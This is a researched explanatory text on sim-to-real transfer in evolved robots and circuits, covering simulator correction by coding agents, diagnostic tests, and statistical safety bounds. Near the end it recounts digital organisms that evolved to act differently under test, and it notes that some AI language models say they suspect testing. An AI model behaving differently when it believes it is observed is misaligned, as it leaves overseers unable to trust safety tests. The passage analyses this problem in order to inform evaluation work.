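The program could discover only bodies that its simulator could represent. It could detect a shortened leg because leg length was one of the things it could change, but it could not have discovered a physical effect missing from its equations of motion, which stayed fixed. It also had to model only one robot, whereas a co-design search needs a simulator that works for bodies nobody has built.

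### Correcting a simulator for robots nobody has built

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of simulator correction for changing bodies. Four coding agents, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, designed the robots. Coding agents are language models that write programs, run them and revise them according to the results. They built their designs from a stock of about 3,000 plastic bricks, beams, gears, motors and other parts, sometimes adding a custom 3D-printed part. They also wrote a timed sequence of motor commands for each robot, and the robots had no sensors to correct their course.

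The robots had to cross ten obstacles, such as a wall, a gap, a seesaw and a hanging cord, each at three levels of difficulty. To pass in simulation, a robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright there for five seconds. It had to do this from a normal start, from a start 1 mm to one side, and with its commands delayed by 50 ms. People then built each passing design by hand and tested it up to three times on the real course, where one success counted as a pass.

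The first version of the simulator used the MuJoCo physics engine, with friction, joint strength and motor power estimated or taken from public data about the parts. Fifteen early designs passed in it. The researchers built all 15 and ran them 44 times, but none crossed its course. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of contact.

One of the agents, Opus 5.5, then corrected the simulator in two ways. It first asked people to make simple measurements of the parts. They tilted a course board until a brick slid, at 23 degrees, which gives a friction coefficient of tan 23°, or 0.42. They also hung weights from joints until the joints gave way. In the simulator, a pin could resist a twist of 24.5 newton-millimetres, more than five times the roughly 4.5 that the real pin held.

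The agent then compared videos of the real runs with simulations of the same robots and added effects that the simulator had lacked:

- Studs pull apart under too much load, and stacked parts can peel away from each other bit by bit.
- Loosely built gears slip, so a motor can whine while the wheels stand still.
- The supply voltage falls when the motors work hard.
- Chains skip teeth.
- Axles rub when they carry weight from the side.

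Domain randomisation could not have produced most of these effects. For example, no choice of friction or mass in the original simulator would have made a battery box come off on a steep ramp.

The researchers split the videos into a training set and a validation set. The agent fitted its changes to the training videos and kept a change only if it also worked on the validation videos. The final simulator correctly predicted the outcome of 35 of 38 runs, including nine of the ten in the validation set. But the agent had used those ten runs to decide which changes to keep, so they were not a fully independent test. The simulator also correctly predicted the outcomes for 20 of the 22 earliest designs, after being fitted to videos of those designs.

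New designs provide better evidence. The agents used the corrected simulator to design robots for the benchmark, and the researchers built all 86 that passed.

| Simulator and task | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | Real pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, early designs | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Corrected, level 1 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| Corrected, level 2 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Corrected, level 3 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
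| Corrected, all levels | 86 | 57 | 66% |

Nehme and colleagues point out that the designs before and after the correction were different, so the rise from 0% to 66% does not measure the effect of the correction alone. Still, chance is a poor explanation for the rise. If the original simulator's true pass rate had been 18%, 15 failures in a row would have happened only about one time in 20.

The fall from 77% to 42% partly reflects harder courses, on which a small error is more likely to cause a failure. But even if a simulator were equally accurate at every level of difficulty, a smaller share of the designs it passed would work when built for harder tasks. Suppose it passes 90% of the designs that would work and 10% of those that would not. If half of the candidates would work, 90% of those it passes would too. If only one in 20 would work, that share drops to 32%, because there are many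 more bad designs than good ones.

The researchers built only the designs that passed in simulation, so they could not measure how many good designs the simulator rejected. It may have rejected some. In a separate task, each agent designed one robot to cross all ten easy obstacles, and two of the four robots crossed six in reality but only five in simulation.

A large evolutionary search in the same simulator also shouldn't be expected to achieve a 66% pass rate. The agents typically needed only about ten simulations to get a pass. They were told that people would build the robot and that battery level, tyre slip and starting position would vary. They also already knew a good deal about machines. A search that scored 100,000 candidates on simulated performance alone would have far more chances to find whatever errors remain in the simulator. The researchers tried a genetic algorithm, a common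 type of evolutionary algorithm, with the full set of parts and the agents' budget of 30 simulations per task. It passed no tasks, so it produced no designs to build.

### Learning from each failure

At the two easier levels, 49 of the 67 designs (73%) that passed in simulation also crossed the real course. The researchers sent each of the 18 failures back to the agent that had designed it, along with the videos. The agent had to write down what went wrong and when. It could then change its own copy of the simulator, altering at most two parameters and adding one. An automatic check accepted the change only if the old design now failed in simulation as it had in reality.

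In one case, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels to cross a row of round bumps. The robot crossed them in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. The model lowered the simulator's friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.387 to 0.30, and the simulated wheels then spun too. It then designed a robot driven by whegs, which are wheels with separate legs in place of a rim, and this robot crossed the real bumps.

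Each new design also had to pass at least three of five simulations with random changes to motor speed, motor strength and starting position, and to any parameters the agent had marked as uncertain. This test used domain randomisation as a filter, much like the timing test for the frog-cell machines. For one of the 18 failures, no new design passed. The researchers built new robots for the other 17, and 13 of them crossed, raising the success rate at these levels from 73% to 93%.

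Much of this gain could come from having a second attempt. The new designs crossed in 13 of 17 cases, or 76%, hardly better than the 73% for the first designs. If the agents had retried the 18 failed tasks with the same 73% chance of success, the total would also have been about 93%. The failed tasks were probably harder than average, so matching the earlier rate on them may well mean that the videos helped. But the experiment can't confirm this, because no group of agents tried again without videos.

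Nehme and colleagues caution that the 93% measures recovery from known failures, not how well the next new design will transfer, because the agents redesigned their robots for the same course on which they had seen them fail. They also think most of the gain came from redesigning after watching the robots fail, but they did not measure how much the simulator changes contributed. Some failures had causes that no simulation of the intended design would include, such as slightly uneven assembly.

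Even the corrected simulator may match the videos with the wrong parameters. A single fixed camera filmed each course, and nobody measured the forces on the robots, so other combinations of parameters might fit the videos equally well but give different predictions for a new kind of robot.

The small corrections that followed each failure have even less support, because each one had to explain only one failed design. Lower friction on the bumps explains why one set of wheels spun, but the agent did not check whether the simulator would then be wrong about robots that had crossed. Each agent made its correction in its own copy of the simulator and used it only for that redesign. Nehme and colleagues leave it to future work to fit one simulator to all the failures at once.

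## Tests that show what a design depends on

Opus 5.5 reproduced its robot's failure in simulation by lowering the friction on the bumps until the wheels spun. Less weight on the wheels or a slightly taller ridge might have reproduced it too. Finding out what a design depends on requires changing one thing, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Some of these tests take a minute at a computer and others need a second robot, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones.

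### Tests inside the simulator

The cheapest test is to run the winning design again with a shorter time step. Real motion does not depend on how finely a computer divides time, so if halving the step changes the score a lot, part of the score came from the calculation. Many integration errors shrink roughly in proportion to the step. If J(h) is the score with a step of length h, and J₀ is the score that a perfect solution of the same equations would give, then

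J(h) ≈ J₀ + ch

for some constant c. Two runs are enough to estimate J₀:

J₀ ≈ 2J(h/2) − J(h)

If a simulation's error shrinks in proportion to its time step, a gait that covers 1,300 mm with 2 ms steps and 1,000 mm with 1 ms steps would cover about 700 mm with vanishingly short ones. A third run with 0.5 ms steps should then give about 850 mm. A very different result would mean that the error is not shrinking proportionally and the 700 mm estimate is unreliable.

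Halving the time step will change some gaits just by making the simulated ground stiffer, because ODE and Bullet remove a set fraction of any overlap between bodies at each step. A shorter step also doesn't correct wrong equations or parameter values. A robot that climbs its 25-degree slope because the simulated friction is too high will still climb it with a shorter step.

The next check is on energy. Friction and drag take energy out of a robot, and on level, motionless ground only the motors can put any in. So

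E(t) − E(0) ≤ W(t)

where E is the robot's energy of motion, height and any springs, and W is the work its motors have done since the start. If a 2 kg robot starts at rest and its motors do 3 joules of work, it cannot raise its centre of mass by more than about 15 cm. A simulated jump of half a metre needs nearly 10 joules, and the simulator must have created the other 7.

Energy losses in a simulation can hide energy added by integration errors. Simulated water, for example, may drain energy from a twitching limb faster than the error supplies it, so the totals look plausible although the limb moves too fast. Switching off the motors, friction and drag, setting the robot moving and checking whether its energy stays constant can reveal the error. This test misses artefacts that create no energy. It would have missed the overflow in Feldt's aircraft brake, and might have missed the box-surfing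 agents, which pushed themselves forwards without pushing anything else back. Detecting the agents' fault requires a similar check on momentum.

### A deliberately different simulator

A design that exploits a mistake in one simulator will usually lose its advantage in a simulator without that mistake. A different simulator can therefore be useful for this test even if it is no more accurate than the first.

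Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 controllers for swarms of e-pucks, along with the scores that seven earlier studies had measured on real robots. The controllers came from 18 design methods and covered 45 missions, but all the design work had used one simulator. Ligot and Birattari ran every controller again in that simulator and in a second one, which they call a pseudo-reality, and compared the predictions with the real scores. They measured the error of each prediction as

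error = ((predicted − real) / real)²

The median error was 1.0 for the original simulator and 0.26 for the second. Taking square roots turns these into percentages of the real score, which are easier to read:

| Controllers | Typical error, original simulator | Typical error, second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 51% |
| Evolved neural networks | about 510% | 100% |
| Combinations of ready-made behaviours | 32% | 30% |
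| Designed by people | 28% | 24% |

For a typical evolved network, the original simulator predicted about six times the score that the real robots achieved. The second simulator was still badly wrong, but its results were a clear sign that the network would transfer poorly to the real robots. Using the second simulator made little difference for the other controllers, which had transferred fairly well.

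The second simulator was much worse at choosing between controllers. Across 43,520 pairs, the original simulator correctly predicted which controller would do better in reality 47% of the time, and the second simulator 54%. When the two controllers came from different families, such as a neural network and a human design, the second simulator was right 67% of the time and the original 51%. Within a family, both were right slightly less than half the time. An engineer could use the second simulator to rule out a method that overfits, but it would be little help in finding the best of ten similar networks.

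To test whether the second simulator was simply more realistic, Ligot and Birattari used each simulator to design 40 new controllers and ran all 80 on real robots. EvoStick's networks lost 81% of their simulated score when they were designed in the original simulator and 86% when they were designed in the second. The losses for Chocolate, which combines ready-made behaviours, were 29% and 25%. The second simulator was therefore no better for designing robots. It had predicted real performance better because the search had not fitted the earlier controllers to its errors. By the same reasoning, a second simulator loses its value if engineers keep choosing designs that do well in it.

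This result is limited because the researchers had originally picked the second simulator by hand to reproduce known drops in performance on two of the missions, and because it shares most of its code with the first. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, which uses the same kind of test routinely, changes only the noise on the sensors, wheels and messages. This test would miss a contact bug present in both versions, so a separate physics engine would be a stronger test. *Towards applied swarm robotics* treats a second simulator as the minimum for simulation studies and real robots as preferable.

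### Replaying a real run

Once the robot is built, its engineers can record the commands its motors receive and send the same commands to the simulated robot. This is better than running the controller in the simulator, because a controller that reacts to sensors issues different commands as soon as the real and simulated readings differ. The engineers then can't tell whether the robots move differently because of the physics or because of the commands.

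Small differences also add up, so a replay of a whole minute will usually drift far from the real run and show little about why. A more useful replay restarts the simulation from the robot's measured position and speed every tenth of a second or so, and records the difference

r = x_real − x_sim

at the end of each stretch, where x is the position. The timing of the large differences suggests where to look. If they occur as the feet land, the contact model is the obvious suspect. If they grow over the session, the battery may be running down or the motors heating up, and if they appear only in fast movements, the missing effect may be the air. Nehme and colleagues' RoboBuilder project used a rougher version of this test when its coding agent compared videos with simulations and found that gears slipped and joints peeled apart.

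A replay can only be as good as the recording, and it covers only the movements the robot actually made.

A robot that performs better than its simulation predicted is as informative as one that performs worse, though people are naturally less inclined to investigate it. Aljalbout and colleagues' performance gap doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it leaves out the sign of the difference. A robot that beats its prediction may be using an effect that the simulator leaves out, as the EV-C wing probably was, or shared sensor fluctuations of the kind that Meeden measured. If such an effect disappears, performance may fall suddenly, and the simulator cannot predict when because it never included the effect.

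A simulator can predict the right distance because two of its errors cancel. Suppose it gives a robot too much grip, which adds 200 mm to the predicted distance, and leaves out the springiness of the robot's legs, which takes 200 mm off. The predicted and real distances will agree even though the real robot depends on its springy legs. Replaying short stretches of the run can separate the two errors if they affect different parts of the stride.

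### Changing one condition at a time

Replay shows when simulation and reality diverge, but often leaves several possible explanations. The next step is to change the robot's circumstances, starting with whatever is easiest to change and restore. Robots wear and rooms warm up during the day, so each test should go from the normal condition to the changed one and back. If restoring the normal condition does not bring back the original behaviour, something else changed too.

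Noise sets the number of repeats. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two conditions, when repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of s, an experimenter needs roughly

n ≈ 16s²/d²

runs in each condition. For a gait that varies by 100 mm from run to run, detecting a change of 100 mm takes about 16 runs per condition, and detecting a change of 50 mm takes 64. A circuit that answers thousands of times a second can be tested this thoroughly over lunch. A walking robot cannot, which is one reason why evidence about robots' dependences is so thin.

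Switching off nearby equipment takes almost no effort. Bird and Layzell do not report trying it on the evolved radio, although Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) states as fact that the circuit passed the hum of a nearby computer straight to its output.

A design can also depend on the measuring equipment. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits that satisfied their fitness test by aliasing, in which a fast signal looks like a slow one because the instrument samples it too rarely. At 100,000 samples a second, for example, a 125 kHz signal gives the same readings as a 25 kHz one. Sampling at 90,000 a second distinguishes them, because the 25 kHz signal still reads as 25 kHz but the 125 kHz signal reads as 35 kHz. The oscillators' frequencies also changed with temperature and with the piece of silicon they ran on.

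The table lists the tests in rough order of cost.

| Test | What it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the time step | Motion created by the integration method | In the 10 Hz spring calculation, halving the step cut the false growth in energy from 51-fold to sevenfold |
| Check the energy | Energy that has no source | A pendulum in the Genesis engine gained about 4% |
| Run a second simulator | Reliance on the errors of the first | Evolved networks for e-pucks |
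| Replay the real commands | The moments at which the simulator goes wrong | Slipping gears in RoboBuilder |
| Change how the score is measured | Exploits of the instrument | Aliasing oscillators |
| Disconnect instruments | A hidden electrical path | Layzell's NOT gate, which needed the oscilloscope |
| Switch off nearby equipment | Outside signals and disturbances | Layzell's oscillators, which stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron |
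| Change the starting state | Effects left over from earlier activity | The same oscillators, which started only if the switches were set in the original order |
| Disable parts that should not matter | Unintended coupling | Unconnected cells in Thompson's tone discriminator |
| Vary the supply voltage | Reliance on strong motors or a steady supply | The fast gaits of the Oslo quadruped |
| Vary the temperature | Reliance on delays and resistances | The tone discriminator |
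| Move the design to another device | Reliance on one device's peculiarities | Whitley and colleagues' pulse circuit, which was dead on two of three other chips |
| Swap nominally identical parts | Reliance on particular components | Layzell's oscillators, whose frequency shifted with new transistors |

A positive result identifies a condition that the design depends on, but not the mechanism. Swapping a transistor, for example, changes the gain, the capacitance and the quality of the solder joints or contacts all at once. A result can also be read too literally. The oscillators stopped because the soldering iron was unplugged, not because an iron was absent. A negative result is weaker still, because it covers only the range that the experimenter tried. A chip that works at 20°C and 40°C may still fail at 60°C.

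### From a falling score to its cause

Garvie and colleagues had to trace a fault of this sort when they evolved circuits to recognise two spoken words. Their transistor array was supposed to output 5 volts for "Charge" and 0 volts for "Move". In early runs the population's fitness improved for a while, then suddenly dropped.

Some circuits scored better the more often the program tested them, and others scored worse, although their configurations had not changed. A run of difficult recordings might explain one bad generation, but not these trends, and random noise would have pushed the scores up and down with no consistent direction. Something in the chip was evidently carrying over from one test to the next.

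The researchers thought the most likely explanation was charge building up in parasitic capacitance, which would also explain the sudden drop. Every candidate ran on the same chip, so circuits that benefited from stored charge could spread through the population until a new variant happened to discharge it. Those circuits would then have lost their advantage all at once.

If this explanation was right, clearing the leftover charge between tests should fix the problem. The program began loading random configurations onto the chip between evaluations. Both kinds of drift became less of a problem, and every solution found after that kept its score through long tests. This is good evidence that the earlier scores depended on the chip's recent history. Nobody measured the charge, so its role is still an inference, as it is for Layzell's oscillators.

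Garvie and colleagues note that a circuit relying on stored charge would be acceptable in use as long as something maintained the charge. However, the original scoring did not check whether the charge would last.

### Putting the tests into the search

The random configurations diagnosed the fault and also stopped evolution from rewarding it. Most of the physical tests in the table can serve both purposes. The search scores every candidate under several conditions, instead of testing only the winner that way at the end, and keeps the candidates with the best average or worst-case score. This is the physical counterpart of domain randomisation, with the advantage that it doesn't require equations for the effects involved.

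Thompson (1997) proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at once, so the search would take no longer than before. The chips would come from separate batches to make them as different as possible. Electric heat pumps would hold each chip at its own temperature, and the chips would run at a range of supply voltages. He wrote that success was not certain, because no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

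Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, carried out a smaller version of the plan. According to Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*, he first listed seven things that could affect the tone discriminator: temperature, power supply, variations in manufacture, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. He then continued evolving the final population from the original experiment on five chips kept at the limits of those conditions. Whitley and colleagues report that he called the apparatus the Evolvatron. A degree of robustness evolved in four cases out of five. Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, took the same approach, with what Garvie and colleagues describe as some success.

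In the cleanest comparison, Garvie and colleagues evolved circuits on only the top half of a real transistor array to steer a simulated robot around obstacles. After 300 generations, a typical controller drove the robot in smooth laps of the arena. The same controller made the robot spin on the spot when it was loaded into the bottom half of the chip. All ten runs produced controllers that worked in the top half and failed in the bottom half.

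Garvie and colleagues then changed only the circuit's placement, which the program now chose at random between the top and bottom halves of the chip in each fitness trial. A controller took about 500 generations to appear instead of 300, but all ten runs produced controllers that worked in both halves, which was worth the extra computation. Because both halves were used during evolution, this shows that circuits can evolve to tolerate differences they are exposed to, but not how they would perform on unfamiliar silicon. The researchers could not test that because they had only one chip.

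Damage can also be one of the conditions. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson proposed making fault tolerance part of the task, instead of adding spare parts afterwards. Some tolerance may evolve even when the task doesn't require it. Gordon and Bentley recount Thompson's argument that evolution tends to settle on designs whose mutants also score well. In the robot controller he studied, one faulty bit of memory had much the same effect as one mutation, and the evolved controller was quite robust to such faults.

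A search can also score candidates partly in a simulator and partly on hardware. Adrian Stoica and colleagues called this mixtrinsic evolution and used it to obtain transistor circuits that worked in both. They also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently on the chip and in the simulator. Such a search would target unmodelled effects, and each circuit it found could help someone improve the simulator.

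Another approach is to let a design depend on its conditions and evolve a new one when they change. In 2004, NASA Tech Briefs described an AND gate that Stoica's project had evolved in simulation for 27°C. As the simulated temperature rose to 180°C, the gate developed a growing spurious response. The search was restarted at 180°C and found a gate that came close to the correct behaviour there. The simulator already included temperature, so the original gate's weakness did not come from physics the simulator left out. The search had scored the gate only at 27°C, and a run at a second temperature would have exposed the problem.

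The project also used real chips, and recovered lost functions at up to 250°C. The plan for a wide range of temperatures was to use a set of circuits, each suited to part of the range, and to start a new search whenever the error passed a threshold. This suits a spacecraft that nobody can repair, but the spacecraft may later be running a circuit that no engineer has examined.

### Conditions nobody thought of

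Somebody has to choose what to vary in a test, whether it comes after the search or during it. Layzell had thought of mains hum but not of radio interference, and Grizou and colleagues had not thought of the room's temperature.

Even a complete list of conditions can produce too many combinations to test. Thompson's seven conditions, each set either high or low, make 128 combinations, and five chips can cover only five at a time. Testing one condition at a time misses faults that appear only when two conditions combine, such as a gait that works with a weak battery or on a slippery floor but fails with both. A design that succeeds on a sample of combinations may also fail on the rest. Gordon and Bentley describe attempts to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, using only some of the 64 possible inputs. The resulting circuits did not generalize, even when the program drew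 a new sample every generation.

Sending the design to another laboratory, where other people run it on other equipment, changes hundreds of conditions at once, including ones that nobody has listed. If the robot fails there, the two teams can make half of the known differences match and test again, then keep halving the remaining possible causes. If a single one of 16 known differences caused the failure, they will find it in four rounds. But a robot that depends on conditions common to both laboratories, such as gravity, indoor air or swept floors, will pass in both.

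## What simulated and physical tests can show about safety

A design that depends on a simulator artefact usually fails the first time someone builds it. One of Sims's twitching swimmers, for example, would have been far slower in real water, and anyone watching would have noticed within a minute. The failure wastes time and parts, but it normally happens in a laboratory where people are looking for it.

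A design that depends on an unmodelled effect can pass every physical test, because the effect is present in all of them. Layzell's NOT gate, for example, worked only while his oscilloscope was connected. Such a design fails when the temperature changes, a technician replaces a part or someone unplugs a nearby device. By then the machine may be working around people who trust it because it passed its tests.

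The first physical test can miss a simulator artefact that the design relies on only rarely. Suppose a delivery robot walks well, but its emergency stop works only with the simulator's exaggerated friction. It could pass weeks of ordinary walking tests and then slide the first time it had to stop suddenly. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes similar problems with robot arms. On real hardware, an arm may still put objects in the right place but press too hard, or avoid collisions but with less room to recover from a mistake. Physical safety tests therefore need to trigger emergencies and measure forces and margins, as well as check whether the robot does its job.

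### Counting faultless runs

Suppose a robot has a probability p of failing dangerously in any one run. The probability of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound.

| Faultless runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at one minute per run |
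|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Half an hour |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 694 days |

A simulator can complete a million runs quickly, but the resulting bound of 3 in a million applies only to the simulated robot. Suppose a leg comes off the real robot in one run out of 50, and the simulator doesn't model joints breaking. All million simulated runs will go well, and adding more would not reveal the fault, whereas 30 real runs would have about a 45% chance of exposing it.

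The formula also requires that nobody used the test to choose the design. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) states this condition for a similar bound. If 1,000 designs each fail in 10% of runs, about 42 will, by luck, complete 30 runs without a failure. An engineer who picked one of those 42 and quoted the 9.5% bound would be wrong about its failure rate.

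The runs must also be independent. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) names linked disturbances and changing environments as complications for this kind of calculation. Both matter a great deal for unmodelled effects. Thirty runs of one robot in one afternoon test its gait 30 times but cover only one set of motors and one room temperature. If the design fails on one in five copies of the robot, testing a single copy will miss the problem 80% of the time, however many times it runs. Ruling out failure on more than 10% of copies requires testing about 30 of them.

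### Combining simulated and real runs

Simulated runs can count towards a real failure rate only if someone knows how often the simulator passes a run that would fail in reality. If d is the share of runs in which this happens, then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

Estimating d requires real runs, each paired with a simulation of the same conditions. If 30 pairs all end without a failure, the upper bound on d is 9.5%. Adding the simulator's 3 in a million gives 9.5003%. The real runs alone give a bound just as low, so when failures are rare and the real record is perfect, a million simulated runs do not improve it.

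Simulation is more useful for estimating an average score, provided the simulated scores rise and fall with the real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim, which in its simplest form calculates

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

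The second term corrects the simulator's bias, and the method gives a confidence interval that is valid even with a limited number of runs. Whether this interval is narrower than one from real runs alone depends on how much the differences between real and simulated scores vary. If the two sets of scores have the same variance s² and correlation r, the differences have variance 2s²(1 − r), which is smaller than s² only if r is above 0.5.

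Badithela and colleagues tried SureSim on a robot arm whose controller had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. They had about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 of them tested both physically and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real tests alone. This reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 25%. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When the researchers left out the second controller's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation did not help.

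The guarantee assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same mix as the real ones. In the experiment, the researchers took them from a separate library of 3D models and filtered for suitable shapes, so the assumption held only roughly. The interval also describes only the average score, and at 0.16 it is far too wide to distinguish a robot that fails once in 100 runs from one that fails once in 1,000.

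In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) use simulators to decide how much weight to give each real run. Before each run, their program places a mathematical bet on whether the result will be above or below the running average, and the size of the bet becomes the run's weight. They prove that this beats a plain average exactly when the weights reduce variance by more than the squared bias they introduce. The simulators don't have to be realistic, as long as they help predict the results.

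The most direct justification for relying on simulated runs would be an upper limit on the simulator's error everywhere the robot might go. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes such a limit, which holds with a stated probability, for every state and command in a chosen range. Engineers could then require a controller to stay safe even with that much error added to its simulated motion. But the limit covers only the variables in the model, so it may not hold on a hot day if the model omits temperature and all the data came from a cool room.

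### Can better simulation replace physical tests?

Some recent simulators predict real results very well. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a neural network that generates video of what a robot would see after each command. The researchers used it to repeat a real-world benchmark of eight robot controllers in 100 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, and the simulated ranking closely matched the real one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.989. Simulation can also cover situations too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a heavy robot. Engineers can add missing effects to simulators as they discover them.

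These results contrast with those of Ligot and Birattari, whose original simulator was no better than chance at picking the better of two swarm controllers. This is probably because their controllers came from searches in that same simulator, while the eight in the benchmark had not been selected for doing well in RoboWorld. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank a controller that reaches new situations or exploits an artefact. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its simulated score. A high correlation between simulated and real scores on existing controllers is therefore weak evidence that the simulator will correctly score the winner of a long evolutionary search.

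Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the error. If a simulator put every controller's failure rate at a tenth of its real value, the correlation would be perfect, but the real robots would fail ten times as often as predicted. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a video-based simulator that achieved a correlation of 0.86 for one controller across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions, but underestimated how often the real robot succeeded. That error is on the cautious side, but another simulator could overestimate success.

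*Physical AI* argues that every substitute for hardware testing must be checked against the physical system. Occasional checks may be enough for comparing controllers that were not optimised in the simulator, and simulation can then replace much of the physical testing. Evolved designs need more checking. Even after its correction, RoboBuilder's simulator passed 29 designs that failed on the real course, and the researchers discovered these failures only by building the designs.

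### Robots that change after testing

All of these bounds apply to a fixed design. A robot that keeps learning or rebuilding itself gradually becomes one that nobody has tested. Its engineers can freeze the design, limit what may change, retest the robot after certain changes, or monitor it while it works.

Freezing is the simplest option, and it keeps the test results relevant for longest. A frozen controller can still respond to damage, as Yu and colleagues' robots did when they lost modules, but only in ways it learned beforehand. The robot can't improve or adapt its body to new ground. Wear, replacement parts or hot weather can still remove an unmodelled effect that the robot depends on.

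Limiting changes to a range that engineers have tested preserves some adaptation, but the testing soon takes a long time. The search on the Oslo quadruped adjusted ten numbers, so trying every combination of their lowest and highest values would mean testing 1,024 robots. At 299 faultless one-minute runs each, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1%, that is about 213 days of walking. These tests would still not cover the values in between, where a robot might behave quite differently. It is easier to limit the consequences of a failure with a separate device that caps the robot's speed and force and that the search cannot modify. The device makes the robot work more slowly, however, and does not prevent it from falling on someone.

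If a robot changed daily, retesting it to the same standard after each change would take about five hours a day. The risk of missing an unsafe version also grows with the number of changes. If 14 successive changes each made a robot unsafe, and each test had a 5% chance of missing it, the chance that at least one unsafe version would get through is 51%.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) offers a way to control this accumulation. Its method, Dejavu, trains new controllers in simulation, then tests them without running them on the robot, using real-world records of the current, safe controller. If the current controller brakes hard in 10% of its visits to some situation and a new one would do so in 20%, a record in which the robot braked hard there counts double.

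Dejavu divides a fixed allowance for error among all future tests. In the simplest form of the method, the first test gets half the allowance, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The shares never add up to more than the whole, however many tests follow. The full method also passes unused allowance on to later tests. In the experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller was at most 10%, including a 2.5% allowance for the first controller being unsafe. A poor simulator produces worse candidates, which need more real data to pass or never pass, but it doesn't weaken this guarantee.

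The guarantee has limits. "Safe" means that the controller's expected cost, such as time spent in a danger zone, stays below a chosen level, so accidents can still happen. The guarantee also assumes that real-world physics stays the same, which rules out wear and changing weather. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks, with one version of each simulator standing in for reality. Dejavu covers only changes to the controller. If a robot lengthens its legs, the same command moves it differently, and reweighting the old records cannot correct for that.

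Monitoring means comparing the robot's movements with a prediction and slowing or stopping it when they differ too much. It is the only one of the four options that can detect the loss of an effect nobody had thought of. It requires an accurate prediction and a threshold that separates trouble from noise. With ten comparisons a second and an alarm at three standard deviations, independent bell-curve noise alone would cause about 97 false alarms an hour. At five standard deviations, false alarms would drop to about one every two days, but the monitor would miss smaller problems.

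The robot also needs a safe way to stop. Zykov and colleagues' nine-legged robot would have tipped over if stopped at certain moments in its fastest gait. If engineers update the prediction after every accepted change, a long series of small changes can take the robot far from the original design without triggering an alarm. Comparing the robot with the original design as well would reveal the drift.

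### Organisms that evolved to pass a test

Repeated testing can influence what evolves, as Charles Ofria discovered with digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves. Some ran faster, and so copied themselves faster, if they performed certain tasks. Lehman and colleagues recount that Ofria wanted to study how the organisms coped with a high mutation rate, without the complication of mutations that sped up their copying.

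Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population stayed level for a while, then started to rise.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test recorded them as slow and did not delete them. Back in the main population, they copied themselves quickly. The organisms did not need to understand the test, because a mutation that switched off copying in response to those inputs protected its carrier from deletion, and the carrier's descendants spread.

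He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Some organisms performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the tasks afterwards.

Ofria fixed the problem by monitoring the organisms in the main population instead of relying on the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors, whose rate in effect served as a fixed baseline.

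The same thing could happen to robots that keep evolving between tests, but only if their sensors can detect a difference between the test and the workplace, such as a particular floor, and behaviour that the test forbids gives them some advantage at work. Repeated tests that decide which designs survive would then favour designs that behave well only on the test floor. A single test of a finished design does not create this selection pressure.

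Some AI language models also say they suspect they are being tested. As with Ofria's organisms, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the system can tell the test from ordinary use. But a language model can work out from what it has read that it may be in a test, without generations of selection by that test, and its suspicion may not change what it does. Ofria's fix is also hard to apply to language models, because he could track a single number, the copying rate, and a model's conduct has no equivalent measure.

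### Safety in open-ended search

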